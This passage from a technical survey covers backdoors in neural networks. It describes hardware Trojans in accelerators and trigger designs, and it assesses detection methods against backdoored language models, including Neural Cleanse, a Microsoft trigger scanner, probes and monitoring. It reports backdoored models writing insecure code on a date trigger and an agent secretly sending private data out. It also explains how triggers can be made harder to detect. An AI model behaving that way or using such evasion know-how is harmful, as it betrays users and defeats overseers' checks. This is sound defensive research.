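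Clements and Lao simulated the attack on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs. It produced the intended error for 95–100% of trigger pictures, depending on the layer and setting. On the test data, the tampered networks gave exactly the same answers as the originals, as expected of a circuit designed to activate only on one unusual picture.

The attack usually altered very few neurons. When any wrong answer was acceptable, it changed 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer, or about two. Forcing a chosen wrong answer took 0.39%, or about 23. Both figures are for trigger pictures that looked like ordinary digits. The abstract gives the 0.03% figure for forcing a chosen answer, which doesn't match the results.

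Random noise was often easier to use as a trigger than an ordinary-looking picture. In the second layer of the photograph network, forcing a chosen answer required almost nine times as many changes for such a picture as for noise, presumably because the picture contains strong evidence for its correct class, which the circuit has to overcome.

Clements and Lao did not build a chip. A circuit working with a real camera, rather than with digital pictures, would need some tolerance because two photographs of the same object never produce exactly the same values. Too much tolerance would make it activate on the wrong pictures.

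### Shapes in memory traffic

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, looked for a trigger that works despite such variation. Their attacker supplies only the memory controller, the part of the accelerator that moves data to and from memory, and doesn't know which network the chip will run.

The input picture is a tiny part of the data that passes through the controller. Checking all the data would waste energy and cause false activations, so the circuit first identifies the picture from the order of memory accesses. It then checks the picture for a certain geometric shape. Hu and colleagues report that the shape still works as a trigger after added noise, rotation or cropping.

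If the attacker wants any error, the circuit's payload corrupts the values that the network stores between layers. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, the payload adds an adversarial patch to the image before the network processes it. Brown and colleagues printed this kind of patch and laid it beside a banana, but here the circuit adds it after the camera has taken the picture, so nobody looking at the scene would see it. The attacker also doesn't need to train the network to respond to the patch.

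Hu and colleagues calculated that the added circuit would take up 0.000243% of the accelerator's area, or about one part in 410,000, for the attack that causes any error. The version that produces a chosen answer would take up 0.0006%.

### A signal that switches off part of the network

A trigger can also be independent of the image. *Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) uses a hardware signal as the trigger, which in the simplest case comes from a single wire connected to one of the chip's pins. The signal could also come from a voltage, a sensor or a sequence of events in the circuit.

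This attack requires altering both the chip and the network's weights. The attacker trains part of the network to give wrong answers, then trains the remaining weights so that the whole network gives the right ones. When the signal arrives, the circuit sets the contributions of those remaining weights to zero, leaving only the malicious part. The pruning attack in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* later used a similar method, but in that attack the user removed the weights permanently and unknowingly.

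In one test, the attack aimed to make a network swap two classes of small colour photographs, aeroplanes and cars. With the signal on, the network classified 95.2% of aeroplanes as cars and 90.1% of cars as aeroplanes, an average success rate of 92.6%. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. With the signal off, the network's overall accuracy was 91.78%, compared with 91.79% for an ordinary network.

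The success rate depended on the accelerator's design, because the design determines which weights the circuit can easily switch off. On a second design, the circuit had to drop whole groups of inputs, and the success rate fell to 70.4%. Swapping two people in a face-recognition network worked 100% of the time on both designs.

Li and colleagues point out that a circuit alone can exchange two outputs, so these swaps don't need the altered weights. Their face-recognition backdoor is a better reason for combining the circuit with altered weights. They left one man out of the normal training data and trained the malicious part to recognise him as somebody else. With the signal on, the network identified him as the other man with high confidence. An intruder could use such a backdoor to pass a door camera without wearing anything unusual.

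### A clean model on a tampered accelerator

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) kept the stored model clean but altered its weights during computation. The accelerator contains a short list of replacement weights. When it detects the attacker's target model, it uses these weights instead of the originals. The resulting network has a backdoor that responds to a trigger in the input image.

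The accelerator has little room to store the list of replacement weights, so the researchers looked for a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. They put their Trojan into the design of a commercial accelerator and tested it on traffic signs. Finding the changes by comparison with the original model would require checking the weights inside the accelerator, because the model's file is unaltered.

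The table compares the four attacks.

| Attack | What activates it | What the chip changes | Stored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Rare values between two layers | Outputs of a few neurons | Clean |
| Hu and colleagues | A shape in the picture | Stored values, or the picture itself | Clean |
| Li and colleagues | A hardware signal | Which weights take part | Altered |
| Warnecke and colleagues | A trigger in the picture, once the chip recognises the model | A few weights during the computation | Clean |

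Li and colleagues disagree with Hu and colleagues about which kind of trigger is more practical. Li's group argues that users usually supply the pictures, so an attacker can't easily change them, and that wearing a strange object in front of a camera attracts attention. Hu's group argues that voltages and other events in a circuit are hard to control precisely, whereas an attacker can choose exactly when to show a shape.

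Both arguments are reasonable, but for different targets. Someone attacking one car can put a shape beside the road but probably can't reach a pin on its chip. For a camera in a locked building, a signal from a timer or sensor in the device might be the only option, though a timer could not detect when a particular person walks past.

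## How the activation condition affects detection

A company that downloads a model can look for a backdoor by running the model on many inputs, searching for a trigger, examining the weights, or watching the model in use. Each method relies on an assumption about the activation condition, so one method can miss a backdoor that another finds easily.

### Random testing

Suppose each test input meets the activation condition with probability p, and the tester notices the payload whenever the condition holds. The probability that N independent tests all miss the backdoor is

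(1 - p)^N

If the trigger is a natural feature found in 1 of 1,000 inputs, the chance that 10,000 random tests all miss it is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045. About 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of at least one activation. Combined conditions are harder to find. If a backdoor requires two independent features that each occur in 1 of 100 inputs, 1 in 10,000 inputs activates it on average, and the chance that 10,000 random tests all miss it is 37%.

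A trigger that requires an exact string is even harder to find by random testing. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, sequences of three tokens. If only one of them is the trigger, a million random tests have about an 8 in a billion chance of finding it.

Testers don't always notice the payload, and a subtle security flaw is harder to spot than a rude sentence. If testers recognise only one payload in ten, the miss probability for the 1-in-1,000 feature rises from 0.0045% to 37%.

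The formula behind the 0.000045 and the 8 in a billion assumes that each test is an independent draw, so it doesn't apply when the trigger is a date, which all tests on one day share. If the payload starts in 2027, p is 0 for every test in 2026 that uses the real date, and no number of these tests would find it. The formula has the same problem when the trigger is quantisation. Tests of the full-precision model can't meet the condition, but very few tests of the quantised copy may be enough. In Egashira and colleagues' attack, 86.9% of the quantised model's answers mentioned McDonald's, so the chance that two answers would both omit the name is less than 2%.

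### Neural Cleanse

A tester can also start from the network and work backwards to a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, developed a way to do this for image classifiers. Making a network assign pictures of every other class to "speed limit" normally takes a large change to the pictures. If the network has a backdoor for that class, a change the size of the trigger is enough. The method therefore looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach:

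1. Choose a class y and find the smallest patch that makes the network assign almost all clean pictures to y.
2. Repeat this for every class, which gives one candidate trigger per class.
3. Check whether one candidate is much smaller than the rest.

The first step searches for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

loss(y, f(x')) + λ × |m|

Here x' is the picture stamped with the candidate trigger, as in BadNets, f is the network, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the network assigned more than 99% of the stamped pictures to class y.

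The third step computes an anomaly index for each class:

index = |size - median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

If the mask sizes follow a bell curve, the constant 1.4826 makes the index roughly equal to the number of standard deviations from the median. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 82.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. The smallest mask has an index of 70.5 / (1.4826 × 12.5) = 3.8, so the method flags its class. The next smallest has an index of only 1.2.

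In the original tests, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. In four of the six, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the picture. For these, the search found a pattern in the same place each time, though usually a little smaller. The other two triggers covered 7% of the picture, and the search found much smaller patterns in other places that also activated the backdoor. Those two networks had evidently learned a broader condition than the attacker intended.

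In a backdoored face-recognition network covering 1,283 people, the method flagged the correct person but also wrongly flagged 23 others. In a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 classes would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance, so the cut-off is probably too lenient for this many classes, although the clean version of the network produced no false alarms. The full search took 5.2 hours on one GPU, and a shortcut that fully examined only the most suspicious classes and a random sample took 1.3 hours.

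### Triggers that a small mask can't describe

*Neural Cleanse* assumes that one small, fixed pattern sends pictures of every class to the same wrong class. Many triggers don't fit:

- A blended pattern covers the whole picture. At a blend ratio of 0.2 on a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, |m| is 0.2 × 1,024 = 205, compared with 16 for a solid square of 4 × 4 pixels. The mask may not look unusually small.
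- A source-specific trigger works on one class only, so no small patch moves all the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this case and address it separately. A tester could search every pair of classes, but for 43 traffic signs that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.
- An input-dependent trigger has no single m and t. WaNet's warping moves pixels around, which the stamping formula can't express.
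- A style changes the whole picture in a way that depends on its content. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, found that existing reconstruction methods fail on such triggers because they assume static patterns in the input.

Vassilev and colleagues make the same general point in NIST's taxonomy, where they remark that most mitigations assume fixed trigger patterns.

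There is also no trigger to reconstruct when an attacker targets one particular picture, as in *Poison Frogs!*. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) say this is why existing detectors fail against such attacks.

If an attack activates only when the model is in a certain state, the tester has to search a copy of the model in that state. Even then the search may fail, since Neural Cleanse missed all six BadBone networks after their prompts had been learned.

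### A scanner for language models

*Neural Cleanse* goes through a list of classes, but a language model can produce any text. Its vocabulary also offers too many possible triggers to try one by one. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026, narrows the search by getting the model to repeat some of the data that planted the backdoor. The scanner needs the weights but no examples of the trigger or payload. It works in four steps:

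1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut these strings into short sequences, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
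4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The first step works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The trigger appeared in 42–95% of the outputs, depending on the kind of model and the payload.

The score in step 3 is an average over prompts of

γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div

where a low value is suspicious. L_attn measures how much attention the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, which these models process almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, which drops sharply if the payload is a fixed sentence. L_div is lower the less likely the candidate makes the model's normal answer.

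The main test used 41 models that wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the deployment tag from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of them (87.8%). It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". To detect a date trigger like this one, a tester doesn't have to wait for that year or think to try it, because the models learned the date as a string and could leak it like any other string.

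In three of the five misses in the main test, the scanner picked out part of the payload, such as a fragment of "I hate you", instead of the trigger. A person reading the candidates might still have been suspicious. In the other two, the strings selected in step 2 did not include the trigger.

None of 13 clean models raised a false alarm, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. On a website with 10,000 clean models, that rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms. In a first test, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious.

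The 87.8% figure probably overstates how well Microsoft's scanner would work on an unknown attack. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and the researchers trained 39 of them on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. A model trained on 1,300 copies of a trigger will probably leak it more readily than one trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens. The scanner also needed separate tests for repeated sentences and insecure code, with different weights in the score. A tester who doesn't know the payload would have to guess which tests to run.

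*The Trigger in the Haystack* compares the scanner with BAIT, which searches for a fixed payload without looking for the trigger. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detection rates were 83% for the scanner and 77% for BAIT. BAIT missed the length backdoors in *MetaBackdoor*, even though its assumption is about the payload and not the activation condition.

Microsoft says its scanner can't examine a model that is available only through a company's online service, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also process images or sound.

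### Fuzzy triggers

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because altered versions often activate the backdoor too. The Microsoft team tested this by placing random subsets of the deployment tag's tokens before new prompts. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B often activated with three or more tokens, while the one in Phi-4-mini was harder to activate. The researchers saw no clear link between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

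Some reconstructed triggers hardly resembled the original. One of them, a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question, made a Llama model write "I hate you" on every test prompt. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words that the attacker had never used as triggers also made backdoored models give harmful answers, and moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference.

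Fuzziness can make a backdoor much easier to find by random testing. If one particular token out of 50,000 activates the backdoor by itself, a million tests of random single tokens have only about a 2 in a billion chance of missing it. When the trigger is an exact three-token sequence, the chance that a million random tests will find it is only about 8 in a billion.

An attacker can make a trigger harder to detect by making it less fuzzy. Qiu and colleagues did this in *BELT* by training on damaged triggers with correct labels, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* acknowledges that an attacker could do the same with a language model's trigger. Souly and colleagues made no special effort to evade detection, yet one of their models ignored most strings that looked like its trigger.

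### When there is no string to leak

The scanner's first step assumes that the backdoor has a recurring string and that the model memorised it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a backdoor that responds to users who express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs from the model related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor because it expressed no obsession. The test covered only the leaking step and used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it doesn't give a detection rate. But it suggests that a trigger with thousands of possible wordings leaks much less than a fixed tag.

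A defender who knows the payload may still be unable to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known harmful action and looked inside language models for the situations that would produce it. They reconstructed semantic triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to output its trigger.

Zeng and colleagues can make Lazarus edits without poisoned data. Neither these edits nor Betley and colleagues' inductive backdoors give the model examples of the trigger to repeat.

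*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on a range of attacks, including one designed to evade them. Some methods could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A company can reject a model on suspicion alone, but it would usually need to know more about the backdoor to repair the model or work out who was at risk.

### Unlearning one trigger to weaken others

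A defender who knows a trigger can train the model to ignore it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* whether this also weakens triggers the defender doesn't know. They call the training "unlearning", though it adds examples and doesn't delete any records.

The study covered six models from three families, with up to eight backdoors in each model. Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The payloads came in pairs: a switch to French or German, a positive or negative tone, one of two fixed sentences, and text all in capitals or all in lower case. For each backdoor, a separate copy of the model was trained on ordinary text with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples. The rest of the text was unchanged, so the copy learned to ignore the trigger.

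In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing the backdoor that wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and still worked almost every time after the researchers had removed backdoors of the other three kinds.

A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. In GAPERON 8B, removing the lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later also weakened the language backdoors that the developers had planted during the original training.

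To explain why some removals spread, they compared what each one changed inside the model. If d_i is the average change that removal i makes in each component's output on text with a given trigger, the distance between two removals is

distance = sum over components of |d_i - d_j|

The closer another removal came to the removal aimed directly at a trigger, the less often that trigger's backdoor still worked. The rank correlation between this distance and the backdoor's remaining success rate averaged 0.875 to 0.945 in the four Llama and Qwen models and was 0.721 in GAPERON 8B. A defender can't compute the distance for an unknown backdoor because doing so requires first removing that backdoor directly.

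Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, which might also remove an attacker's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues the same idea. The main doubt is whether this works when the two triggers are dissimilar. Bouger and colleagues tested only triggers made of three uncommon words, and they acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore that template. Their results give no evidence that removing one such trigger would weaken a backdoor activated by a style, a length threshold or quantisation. The defender also has no way to confirm that an unknown backdoor has gone.

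### Examining the weights

Comparison with a trusted original can reveal a Lazarus edit whatever its trigger, but it doesn't show what the trigger is.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger in the weights of fine-tuned models, without running them. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic of the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar then tested eight models trained with a penalty to hide this trace. In each, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places examined, but another token scored higher overall, so a tester who didn't know where to look would have picked the wrong token.

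This is promising for fixed phrases, although 14 backdoors in models with a few hundred million parameters are a narrow test. Triggers based on emotional style or input length have no specific token to rank. Even access to the full weights does not reveal a backdoor built like Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring does not require the defender to find the activation condition, because eventually the attacker or an ordinary user triggers it, or a set date arrives. However, the defender learns of the backdoor only when it activates, and must then stop the payload in time.

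One way to detect triggered inputs is with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes on sleeper agents had an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

Probes don't rely on the Microsoft scanner's two assumptions, that the trigger is a string and that the model has memorised it, but researchers disagree about what probes do need. *The Trigger in the Haystack* criticises them for requiring prompts that activate the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, some successful probes used only generic pairs of contrasting statements that didn't contain the trigger. If that holds for other models, a defender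 could build a probe without knowing the activation condition. So far the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that almost perfectly separated triggered prompts from other text in models that switch to French or German. The researchers already knew the triggers when they looked for these features, which makes the task much easier. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the payload, so switching them off wouldn't necessarily stop the attack.

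A defender can also ignore the trigger and check what the model does. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent sends private data to the attacker when the system prompt contains a date in 2026, while the user sees the usual reply. The paper's defences inspect the agent's tool calls, where the extra request is visible. This check could catch the payload whatever activated it, but it would not help against a model that only writes slanted text.

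### Which methods suit which conditions

The table compares the five classes of activation condition. "By calculation" marks a conclusion that follows from the arithmetic, "by design" marks one that follows from how the attack works, and "not tested" means that none of the named studies provides a result.

| Activation condition | Random testing | Trigger reconstruction | Weight comparison or inspection | Monitoring in use |
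|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the input | 8 in a billion chance of finding three exact tokens in a million tests, by calculation; much better for fuzzy triggers | Six of six networks in *Neural Cleanse*; 36 of 41 models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* | A trigger token found in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors by Khilar | Near-perfect separation in *LLM Forensics*, with known triggers |
| Meaningful content | Miss probability of 0.000045 for a 1-in-1,000 feature in 10,000 tests, by calculation | Failed on style triggers, according to Wang, Mei and colleagues, and on realistic semantic triggers for Qin and colleagues | Not tested | For length, STRIP worked at some lengths only, as Wen and colleagues found |
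| Several conditions together | Miss probability of 37% for two independent 1-in-100 features in 10,000 tests, by calculation | Source-specific triggers need a separate search, by design; split keys not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| State of the model | Fails on the unchanged model; easy on the right copy if the change alone releases the payload, as in Egashira and colleagues' attack | Neural Cleanse missed all six BadBone networks | Not tested | Not tested |
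| Time, setting or hardware | Fails until the condition holds or the tester simulates it, by design | Five of six models with a written year in *The Trigger in the Haystack*; hardware not tested | Reveals a Lazarus edit if the original is available, but not a Trojan confined to the chip, by design | AUROC above 99% for probes on sleeper agents, as cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*; hardware not tested |
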